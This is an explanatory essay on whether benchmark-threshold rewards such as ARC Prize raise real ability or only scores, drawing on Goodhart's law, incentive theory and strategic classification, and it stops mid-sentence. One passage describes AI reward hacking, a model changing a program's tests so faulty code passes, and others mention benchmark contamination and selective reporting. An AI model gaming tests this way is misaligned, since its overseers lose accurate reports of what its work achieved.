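# Whether rewards tied to benchmark thresholds change capability or only the measured score

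## How a score can rise with or without the ability behind it

Governments, funders and AI developers often promise money, permission or praise to whoever reaches a stated score on a test. They hope the reward will lead people to improve the ability the test measures, but people may find a way to raise only the score.

A recent example comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs yearly contests for AI systems. In its ARC-AGI-2 contest, a system sees a few solved picture puzzles, works out the rule and applies it to a new picture. Under the 2026 rules, published in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the first eligible entry to score at least 85% on a private set of puzzles would win $150,000. An entry at 84% would get none of that money but could still win smaller prizes for its rank. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives the previous year's best score as 24%,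 among 1,455 teams. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, with a top score of 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the four shared the bonus.

It is unclear whether the systems got better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems or only at ARC-AGI-2. The effect of the $150,000 bonus is also unclear, because AI models in general improved a great deal over the same months and nobody ran the contest again without the bonus. One possible sign of broader ability is that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, also came second on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games with no stated rules, 1.40 percentage points behind the leader according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. But ARC-AGI-3 also had prizes, so entrants had reason to prepare for that test too.

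### Terms

Ability is how well a person, an organisation or an AI model does across all the tasks that matter, including tasks that no test contains. A score is the number from one particular test. For AI models, that test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Schools and hospitals use exams or performance indicators for the same purpose.

A threshold, such as the 85% above, is a fixed score at which a reward, sanction or permission begins to apply. A conditional reward is money, permission or status given only for meeting a stated score or condition. An audit measure is a second measure of the same ability, with no reward attached, used to check whether a gain is real. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that doesn't reflect a gain in ability.

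Real schemes seldom fit one of these terms neatly. In June 2025, South Korea's government launched a project to build domestic AI models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That target moves whenever the leading models improve, so it is hardly a fixed threshold. Benchmarks also made up only 40 of the 100 points used to decide which teams stayed in the project, and teams that advanced got more computing support. In August 2026, the government cut the startup Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

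### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Discussions of such schemes nearly always cite "Goodhart's law", usually in words that Goodhart did not write. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, proposed that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". By pressure he meant an attempt to use the regularity for control. Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with a certain kind of bank deposit, and limits those deposits to restrain spending. Banks can then invent a new kind of asset that escapes the limit, and the old relationship no longer holds. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that Goodhart meant real regularities rather than flukes in the data, though they depended heavily on the institutions of the period the data came from.

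Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, argued more broadly in the 1970s that the more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These deals made the clearance rate less accurate and sentencing less just.

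The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the audit of British universities, and builds on earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship that policymakers relied on for control, which can break without anyone cheating. Campbell's is about corruption, which comes in degrees and can damage the activity being measured as well as the measure. Strathern's has no degrees, since a measure simply stops being good when it becomes a target. None of the three implies that a targeted measure must become worthless or that ability stays flat. An inflated exam score may still separate strong pupils from weak ones, and a school can teach more mathematics and inflate its mathematics scores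 in the same year. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, and he wanted safeguards such as outside evaluators.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that using a metric can help improve a system up to some point, beyond which further effort to raise the metric is useless or harmful. If so, the questions are how much of a given score gain reflects real ability, and how strong a reward must be before most of the gain does not.

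The authorities who set targets also want to show that people are meeting them, so they may hold back from intervening when they notice manipulation in order to claim a success. This description comes from a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, reprinted in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018).

### How scores rise

A pupil who learns more mathematics does better on most mathematics tests. Whoever pays the reward wants this broad learning. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher who studies school tests, favours a standard for it from the testing expert Audrey Qualls, that students know something only if they can use it "when confronted with unfamiliar particulars". He cites it in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, an interview with Barker (2019). Similarly, an AI model trained on more and better material of many kinds improves even on tasks that its developers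 never had in mind.

Teachers can also shift time to what the test covers. A test samples a small part of a curriculum, and teachers have repeatedly told Koretz that they cut important content because it wasn't on the test, including in Kentucky, where money depended on school scores. Their pupils learn the tested material, but whether their overall ability rises depends on what the teachers cut.

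AI developers make the same kind of shift when they train on the test task, which means training with knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark uses but not its actual items. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC contest trained a small model using artificial puzzles. Other developers build software around a model without changing the model itself. Poetiq's ARC solver has a model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, fixes its errors and combines several attempts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one observer's objection that the method is specific to ARC and might not carry over to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is for general use. Settling the question would take results on other kinds of task, since a higher ARC score would not show whether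 the system works beyond ARC.

Familiarity with a test's format can raise a score without any change in the ability being tested. A pupil who cannot work out an answer may still be able to rule out two of four options, which raises the chance of a correct guess from a quarter to a half. Koretz calls teaching such tricks coaching. It inflates a score if the pupil would do worse once those details of the test changed. Format also matters on ARC-AGI-2, where a system submits two answers for each test picture and gets full credit if either is exactly right. An entrant whose system used to submit the same answer twice can gain points just by making the second one different, but that gain would disappear on a test that allowed only one answer.

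"Teaching to the test" means directing preparation at what a known test contains or how examiners mark it. It includes both shifting what is taught toward the test's content and practicing its format, and it may or may not raise ability.

An average score also rises if the weakest candidates don't take the test. Some schools remove low-scoring children from the roll, which is known as off-rolling, or hold them back a year. An AI developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. If ten versions have the same ability and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be, on average, about 3 points above their true ability.

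The most extreme cases are falsified results and memorised answers. Campbell described a programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this. The nearest equivalent for AI models is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains a benchmark's items or close copies of them. It can happen by accident, since test items leak onto the web and developers train on much of it. *ARC Prize 2025* discusses contamination and overfitting as problems for AI benchmarks, and the ARC contest guards against them by running entries on private puzzles without internet access.

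An AI model can also produce the false result itself. A model asked to repair a program may change the program's tests so that the faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward or passing tests without doing what the task was for. Gaming is the broader term for any effort that raises a score without raising ability. Off-rolling is gaming, but extra lessons on tested content usually are not, because pupils learn something from them.

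### Elicitation

A model's score can also jump without any further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives that model 62.7% on the game benchmark. It was tested with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves, which lets the model keep notes of its own choosing as it plays. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. Faisal reports a similar gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with the developer's, and explains that the developers' harnesses let a model carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

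This is elicitation, which means bringing out ability that a model already has through prompting, tools, test set-up or light training. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher because the software around it changed. The model learned nothing between the two runs, so the gain is not new ability. It is not fraud either, because nobody gave the model the solutions, it won the games, and a user with the same software could get the same performance.

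Comparing scores across set-ups can show a large gain when the model has not changed, for example if last year's score comes from the standard harness and this year's from the developer's own. A reward that began at 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would have gone to GPT-6 Astra under one harness but not the other. The case is less clear when the surrounding software contains so much knowledge of one test that it does part of the solving. Poetiq's specialised solver comes close to this.

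### Three checks

The score alone is not enough to determine which of these things happened. The most direct check is whether the gain also appears on an audit measure. Koretz and colleagues did an early version of this check in 1991, in an American school district that had replaced one multiple-choice test with a similar one. Third-grade mathematics scores immediately fell by half a school year, then returned to the old level within four years. When the researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, scores on it had dropped by half a school year. Pupils were apparently doing well on whichever test the district currently used. The comparison does not separate the effects of shifted content and coaching.

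Another check is whether the gain lasts after the reward ends. If it disappears, it may have come from extra effort on the day of the test. This check can mislead, because people also forget things they really learned, and a trick that still works will keep a score high. A finished AI model does not forget, so for AI the check has to be whether the developer's later models keep the gain after the reward ends.

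It also matters whether subjects, patients or conduct that nobody measured got worse, which can happen even where the rewarded ability improved. An audit measure doesn't check for this, because it covers the same ability as the rewarded test. Campbell cited an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

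### Reading a 20-point gain

Suppose a school bonus depends on a mathematics test, and the average score rises from 50 to 70. On an audit test it rises from 50 to 55. If both tests cover the same ability on the same scale, 5 of the 20 points are real and 15 are score inflation. The gain on the rewarded test is then four times the real gain. That ratio would not be unusual. Koretz told Barker that several American studies found gains on high-stakes tests to be three to six times what they should be.

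That interpretation depends on how well the two tests match. Suppose the rewarded test is half arithmetic and half geometry, and the audit test is half arithmetic and half statistics. Pupils make real gains of 10 points in arithmetic and 30 in geometry, but none in statistics.

| | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded test | (10 + 30) / 2 | 20 |
| Audit test | (10 + 0) / 2 | 5 |
| All three topics, equally weighted | (10 + 30 + 0) / 3 | 13.3 |

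The two test results are the same as before, but nobody has gamed anything. If all three topics count equally toward the ability that matters, the real gain is 13.3 points and the inflation is 6.7 points, less than half the inflation found by simple subtraction.

A gain on the audit test can also overstate learning. If both tests are multiple-choice and pupils have learned only to eliminate wrong options, their audit scores may rise by 5 points even though they know no more about the subject. Comparing raw gains can also mislead when the tests have different scales. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the rewarded test and 5 on the audit test, gains of 20 and 5 points are both one standard deviation. Finally, pupils who see that the audit test carries no reward may not try very hard on it, which hides learning that did take place.

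Even a well-matched audit test doesn't show whether the bonus caused the gain. If similar schools without the bonus also gained 5 points on it over the same period, the bonus probably added nothing to what pupils could do.

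## What incentive theory predicts when a test covers only part of an ability

Economists usually analyse a bonus as a deal between a principal, such as a school authority, and an agent, such as a teacher. The principal can't observe the agent's effort, so pay depends on a number that the effort influences. In early models the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of a bonus was that it exposed the agent to bad luck. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several tasks, which adds the drawback that a bonus for one task can draw time away from the others.

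Their opening example is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested on standardised exams and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Either can happen in the model, depending on how effort spent on one kind of teaching affects the effort available for the other.

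### Two tasks, one of them measured

Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and nothing measures higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching then reduces to:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more higher-order teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the teacher gives up half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If higher-order teaching is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5. A negative bonus would reward teachers for letting scores fall, so in practice the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

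The ratio can also be negative, as when drilling arithmetic makes it easier to teach mathematical reasoning. The bonus then produces more of both, and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. The contractor doesn't mind working up to some number of hours for a fixed wage and will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all the hours to speed, so the best contract has no bonus. This result depends on the contractor having no preference between spending an hour on speed and spending it on care. If careful work is a pleasant change from rushing, a small bonus moves only some of the hours.

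Prendergast (1999), a review of research on incentives in firms, makes the general prediction that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence from American electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. But evidence about which contracts firms choose doesn't show what a bonus does to the quality of unmeasured work.

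Their other remedy is to divide the job. One teacher could teach basic skills with a strong bonus while another taught higher-order thinking for a fixed wage. That removes the competition for one person's time, but it doesn't stop a teacher from raising basic-skills scores dishonestly.

### Distortion

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay for something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. How far they fall short depends on how closely the actions that raise the measure match those that create value for the principal.

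*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates two faults in a measure. Risk is the part of the score that comes from luck, and distortion is the mismatch between the actions that raise the score and the actions that create value. A longer exam reduces risk, but it doesn't reduce distortion if the same tricks work on the extra questions. Distortion can also exist when scores and ability were closely correlated before rewards were introduced. Pupils who know more may do better on a test even though the easiest way to raise its scores is to teach pupils how to eliminate wrong options.

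### A worked example

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to statewide tests in order to improve a performance rating. A small model shows when a bonus leads to teaching and when it leads to this. Let e be real effort, with each unit raising both ability and the score by one point. Let g be gaming, with each unit raising the score by k points and ability by none. The score gain is e + kg, and the agent earns p per point. If the two efforts have separate costs, e²/2 and g²/2, the agent maximises:

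p(e + kg) − e²/2 − g²/2

The agent increases real effort and gaming until another unit of either brings no net gain, which gives e = p and g = kp. The score therefore rises by p + k²p, of which p is real improvement in ability, so the real share of the gain is 1/(1 + k²). That share is 80% for k = 0.5, 50% for k = 1 and 20% for k = 2. With p = 10 and k = 2, the score rises by 50 points and ability by 10.

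The size of the bonus does not affect this share, because doubling p doubles both the learning and the score inflation. That changes if gaming has a set-up cost F, such as the effort of obtaining the test items. The agent then games only if k²p²/2 is greater than F, so a small bonus produces only real gains, while a larger one produces both real gains and score inflation.

If each point of ability is worth 1 to the principal, the value created minus the cost of both efforts is p − p²(1 + k²)/2, so the best bonus is p = 1/(1 + k²). That bonus achieves a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of the benefit the principal could get by observing and paying for real effort directly. As a numerical example of Baker's point, when k = 2, the best bonus achieves only a fifth of the possible benefit.

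Now let the two efforts compete for the same time, so that the cost is (e + g)²/2. An hour of real effort earns p and an hour of gaming earns kp. If k is below 1, the agent does no gaming. If k is above 1, the agent does nothing else, and real effort disappears. An intermediate case adds a term ceg to the separate costs, where c runs from 0 (no competition) to 1 (full competition). The real share of the score gain is then:

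| k | Separate costs (c = 0) | Some competition (c = 0.5) | Same time (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Any split |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Competition for time helps when gaming is inefficient but hurts when it is efficient, and it can even make ability fall. The model so far assumes that the agent does nothing without a bonus, but most teachers would teach anyway. Suppose a teacher willingly gives five hours of real teaching for a fixed wage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor would give careful work. With full competition and k above 1, the bonus leads the teacher to spend those five hours on gaming too, so the score rises while pupils learn less than they did before the bonus.

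All of this assumes a constant payment per point, without the jump in pay that a threshold creates.

### Can a better scoring rule bring out real effort?

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (2015), the paper that named the field, treated such changes as gaming and looked for scoring rules that stay accurate despite them. But a rule that people's effort cannot affect also gives them no reason to improve.

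Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator can get the kind of effort it wants. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count and every point is worth the same, the student studies, because an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

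In the worked example, k is 1.5 on each measure, and the efforts compete for the same time. The student would not study at all if only one measure were used, but would do nothing except study if both were used together. Measures can produce this result exactly when no mixture of unwanted efforts can match the scores from an hour of study in less than an hour. Here, matching them would take two-thirds of an hour of cheating plus two-thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each measure, a third of an hour of each would be enough to match it, and no weighting of the two measures could make the student study.

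Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any rule that rewards higher scores can bring out the desired effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too. With n equally weighted measures, real effort can persist under full competition for time as long as k is no more than n. This supports using several tests instead of one, unless one trick, such as eliminating wrong options, works on all of them.

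The evaluator also has to know how each kind of effort affects each score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) showed why this is hard in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Suppose an employer favours applicants who contribute to open-source software, and applicants respond by contributing more. The rule improves them only if contributing makes people better engineers, but the data on past applicants could look the same if good engineers merely happened to contribute more. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that reliably produce improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

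They define improvement as the average change in true quality once people have responded to the rule. If the change is positive, the rule "incentivizes improvement"; otherwise, it incentivizes gaming. This is a low bar. In the worked example with separate costs and k = 2, the rule counts as producing improvement even though 80% of the score gain is inflation.

They also show that a rule can produce improvement even when it uses a feature that has no effect on quality, if changing that feature together with something that does affect quality is easier than changing it alone. A multiple-choice test can therefore lead pupils to learn if learning makes the test-taking tricks easier to use.

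Later work has not removed the need for this causal knowledge. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Jin and colleagues that a rule can produce improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. This matches the case of full competition above but not the case of separate costs, where the agent does some of both. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that earlier models usually assume the division between improvement and gaming is known, but evaluators often don't know it. Its model uses no fixed list of real features and lets the extent of manipulation depend on the rule.

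### Weighting the items of an AI benchmark

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied the multitask model to AI benchmarks in May 2026. A designer publishes a benchmark score, which is a weighted sum of the scores on individual test items. An AI lab sees the weights and decides how much to spend on each kind of training. The designer wants the weights that produce the most social value after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of risk. The answer is:

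v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The best weight for each item |
| w | The value to society of better performance on each item |
| M | Improvability: how much item scores rise in response to the weights. The entry for a pair of items is large if the same training raises both |
| Σ | Noise: variation in item scores that comes from chance in training or testing |
| r | The lab's aversion to risk |
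| ⁻¹ | The matrix inverse, which plays the part of division |

M equals AC⁻¹Aᵀ, where A records how much each kind of training raises each item, Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and C sets the cost of training.

With a single item, the formula for the best weight becomes v* = xw/(x + rs), where x is improvability, w is the item's value, r is the lab's aversion to risk and s is noise. If x, w and r are all 1, the best weight is 0.8 when s is 0.25 and 0.5 when s is 1. A cautious lab invests less in a score that may not move even if its model gets better, so a strong incentive on a noisy item costs more than it is worth. If the lab doesn't mind risk (r = 0), the best weight equals the item's value.

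Competition can reverse this. When two labs compete for a prize that goes to the higher score, r is replaced by a number that depends on the prize and is negative if the prize is large enough. Noisy items then get extra weight, which weakens the incentive in a race where the labs would otherwise spend too much.

Haupt and colleagues then audited the items in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They estimated value, improvability and noise separately and did not calculate the best weights. They found that:

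- Few items matched work in which people want AI. Only 6% of the weight linking items to work activities, under the automation measure, fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% fell on valued activities where they wanted little or no AI.
- In a comparison of 317 items, every one of the 52 mathematics items did worse on the two worker-preference measures than some general-knowledge item.
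- Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half the items, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for 35%, and more pretraining on general text for 14%. The median cost was about $8,500 for the first group and $250,000 for the last, so equal weights would tend to steer labs toward fine-tuning.
- Items from HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, had about three times the noise of items from the knowledge test MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty.

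The measure of value is narrow. It comes from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with, and a language model matched the test items to those tasks. It leaves out consumers, firms, students, scientists and safety, so the mathematics result doesn't show that mathematical ability has little social value.

The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than leading models. The fine-tuning data was also entirely mathematical, so the estimated $385 cost of improving on one HellaSwag item about performing tricks with trained dogs is the cost of doing so with mathematics examples.

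The theory has a more basic limit in explaining score inflation, because Haupt and colleagues assume that society values the item scores themselves. A lab that raised a score by memorising answers would therefore appear to have created social value. Their formula can correct a benchmark that gives too much weight to unimportant abilities, but it has no separate term for gaming effort and no k.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat contamination and other optimisation for a benchmark as something that degrades the test. In their model, an item that is half exposed in this way loses half its power to distinguish between models. This describes the damage to the benchmark, but not how much gaming a given reward would cause.

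### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Gaming is only one reason a high score can overstate ability. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, and the first can occur without dishonesty or even any response to the reward.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. Picking the top scorers selects for luck as well as ability. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points, candidates who score 20 points above average are on average only 16 points above average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest variant to deal with because the evaluator can calculate the expected shortfall and allow for it.

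Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure on a measure moves it beyond the range where anyone checked its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Its readings predict damage well on ordinary days, but they predict it badly in a hurricane. A correction based on ordinary days doesn't help, so this variant is harder to anticipate.

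Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, without achieving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a system that learns to predict human ratings may score answers higher for being longer. Training a model to raise those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

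Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the possibly untrue story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The worked example above is also a case of adversarial Goodhart, because the bonus gives the agent an interest in the score and the agent finds a way to raise it that the principal had not considered.

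El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or does harm depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are extremely rare, a very high score still tends to mean a good result. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gaps, and further optimisation can make the true result worse. For a test, the danger is therefore greatest if a few methods, such as using a leaked answer key, can raise the score enormously without any ability.

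### What theory leaves to measurement

None of these models gives the size of k, but it can be estimated from observed gains because, with separate costs, the score gain is (1 + k²) times the real gain. Koretz's ratio of between three and six for American high-stakes tests implies a k between about 1.4 and 2.2.

But that calculation assumes that teaching and gaming don't fully compete for time. If they did, the same ratio could come from a mixture of schools, some where k is below 1 and all the gain is real, and others where k is above 1 and none of it is. The remedy might then be quite different. Comparing bonuses of different sizes would help. If the real share of the gain falls as the bonus grows, that suggests gaming takes a fixed amount of effort to start, while a constant share fits the simpler model.

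The value of k can also vary between tests, and over time for the same test. When test items leak, gaming takes less effort and k rises. An AI developer that has a benchmark's answers can easily add them to its training data, so k would be very large unless the developer feared discovery or thought doing so was wrong.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for such effects across AI labs. The study counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading lab had publicly reported a score on it, then estimated each model's capability separately from those benchmarks and from the rest. It compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps that random divisions of the benchmarks would produce, and found no statistically significant evidence that labs were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively. However, the test was weak, because a lab may report a score on a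 benchmark it never trained for, and the comparison would not detect a trick that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks.

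## What a fixed and published threshold adds

In the worked example, a constant payment per point gave everyone the same reason to improve, whatever their starting score. A threshold attaches the whole reward to one score, so a person's response depends on how far from that score they start.

Suppose a college gives a prize worth 50 to any student who scores at least 70, and the real effort needed to gain d points is d²/2, measured in the same units as the prize. A student at 65 needs 5 points, which take 12.5 units of effort, so the prize is worth the work. At 60 the effort equals the prize, and below 60 it exceeds the prize. Only students no more than 10 points below the threshold respond, and they stop at 70 because further points take effort and earn nothing. A student at 50 has no reason to improve, and neither does a student at 75, who already gets the prize.

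A threshold prize can cost the college less than a payment per point. The student at 61 gains 9 points for a prize of 50, while getting the same gain with a payment per point would require the college to pay 9 per point, or 81 in all. But that payment would have produced a 9-point gain from every student, including those at 50 and 75. The prize's uneven effect resembles the results in *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010), which found that pupils in the middle of the range in Chicago gained and the weakest did not.

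In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for AI developers who may release a model only if it meets a fixed safety standard. A developer meets the standard exactly if release is worth more to it than the cost of doing so, and otherwise submits nothing.

### Gaming can bring the prize within reach

If students can also game the test, with gaming as effective as real effort (k = 1) and separate costs for the two, they minimize the total cost of gaining D points by getting half from each. That total is D²/4, which is less than 50 for anyone within about 14 points of the threshold.

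| Starting score | Real gain without gaming | Score gain with gaming | Real gain with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 58 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The student at 60 only breaks even without gaming; the table assumes that this student makes the effort.)

Gaming halves what the student at 60 learns. But the student at 58, who would otherwise have given up, gains 6 real points because gaming covers the other half of the distance. Although an audit measure would show that half of every score gain was inflation, preventing the gaming would not have doubled the learning.

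The effect of gaming on total learning depends on where students start. If there are 100 students at each point of the scale, then without gaming about 1,000 of them respond and gain 5 points on average, or 5,000 in total. With gaming, about 1,414 respond and gain 3.5 real points on average, which is again about 5,000 in total, but the college gives 41% more prizes to students who respond, and the total score gain doubles to 10,000. Gaming reduces total learning if most students start just below 70 and increases it if most start at 58.

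More effective gaming widens the band further, to 10 × √(1 + k²) points. When k is 2, the band is about 22 points wide, but only a fifth of each gain is real, as with payment per point. The benefit also depends on gaming and real effort not making each other harder. If they compete fully for the same time and k is above 1, more students reach 70, but entirely by gaming, and the student at 65 who would have gained 5 points by learning learns nothing.

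### Noise in the score

Real scores include some luck, so effort buys a better chance of passing rather than a certain pass. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and each student picks the amount of real effort that maximises 50 times the chance of passing, minus the cost. Without gaming, the best choices are:

| Starting level | No luck | Luck with a standard deviation of 2 points | Luck with a standard deviation of 5 points |
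|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 65 | 5 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |

A little luck makes the student at 65 aim above the threshold for safety, and gives the student at 70 a reason to work. It also discourages students further from the threshold, so the band of students who make a serious attempt shrinks from 10 points to about 7. When luck plays a larger part, nobody does more than about 4 points of work, because an extra point of work raises the chance of passing by at most 8 percentage points.

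In *Achievement Effects of Individual Performance Incentives in a Teacher Merit Pay Tournament*, Brehm, Imberman and Lovenheim describe how an award cutoff can also affect effort the following year. In their model, teachers judge their own ability by their distance from the cutoff, and those who came close then try harder. If the scores are too noisy, teachers learn little from them and do not respond.

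Luck also favors students who take the test repeatedly, just as it favors an AI developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. When luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, a student whose true level is 65 has a 16% chance of passing any one test without further work. If the college counts the best of ten separate attempts, the chance rises to 82%, so a pass is weak evidence of ability unless attempts are limited.

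### When to announce what the test contains

So far, everyone has known both the threshold and what the test covers. The authority could instead keep the content secret, hoping that pupils will study everything. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared this choice to whether police announce where their speed traps are. If they do, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they don't, drivers may slow down everywhere, or may decide that the risk of a fine is too small to slow down at all.

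Lazear concluded that the better policy depends on how burdensome learning and monitoring are. Suppose a course has 100 topics, the test covers 20 of them, and a pupil earns a reward of 1 for each tested topic that he or she knows. Measure the effort of learning a topic in the same units as the reward. If the school announces the 20 topics, any pupil who can learn a topic with effort below 1 learns only those 20. If the school keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it brings an expected reward of 0.2. A pupil who needs effort of 0.1 per topic then learns all 100, but one who needs 0.4 learns none.

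Secrecy is therefore better only for pupils who learn easily. This matches Lazear's conclusion that weaker learners need to know the exact requirements, while abler ones do better with a vaguer standard. In a mixed class, secrecy produces more learning on average as long as more than a fifth of the pupils learn easily, although the rest then learn nothing. The result also depends on the length of the test, because with 50 topics on it, even the pupil with a cost of 0.4 would study the whole course without knowing which topics were coming.

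The school can also announce more topics than it tests. If it announces 40 topics and tests 20 of them, each has a 50% chance of appearing, and the pupil with a cost of 0.4 learns all 40, twice as many as under full announcement.

In the example, everything pupils learn for the test counts as real learning. Keeping the topics secret would not stop coaching in test-taking tricks that work on any topic.

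### Contests between similar pupils

A school authority that uses the same threshold every year needs each year's test to be equally hard. Test designers usually achieve this by repeating some items and keeping the format similar, so teachers also learn what to expect. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, cite districts where teachers replaced original writing with finding mistakes in prepared passages, and Arizona teachers who set only mathematics story problems in the format of one test.

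In their model of coaching, an hour of ordinary teaching adds one unit of skill. An hour of coaching adds θ units, where θ is less than 1, and raises the score by a further μ units with no gain in skill. The two compete for the same class time, so teachers coach if θ + μ is more than 1. If θ is 0.3 and μ is 0.9, an hour of coaching adds 1.2 to the score and teachers coach, though pupils learn less than a third of what they would from ordinary teaching. If new items and formats reduce μ to 0.5, the total falls to 0.8 and teachers go back to ordinary teaching.

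But a wholly new test each year makes a fixed score meaningless, because nobody can tell whether 70 this year is as good as 70 last year. Barlevy and Neal solve this by paying for rank:

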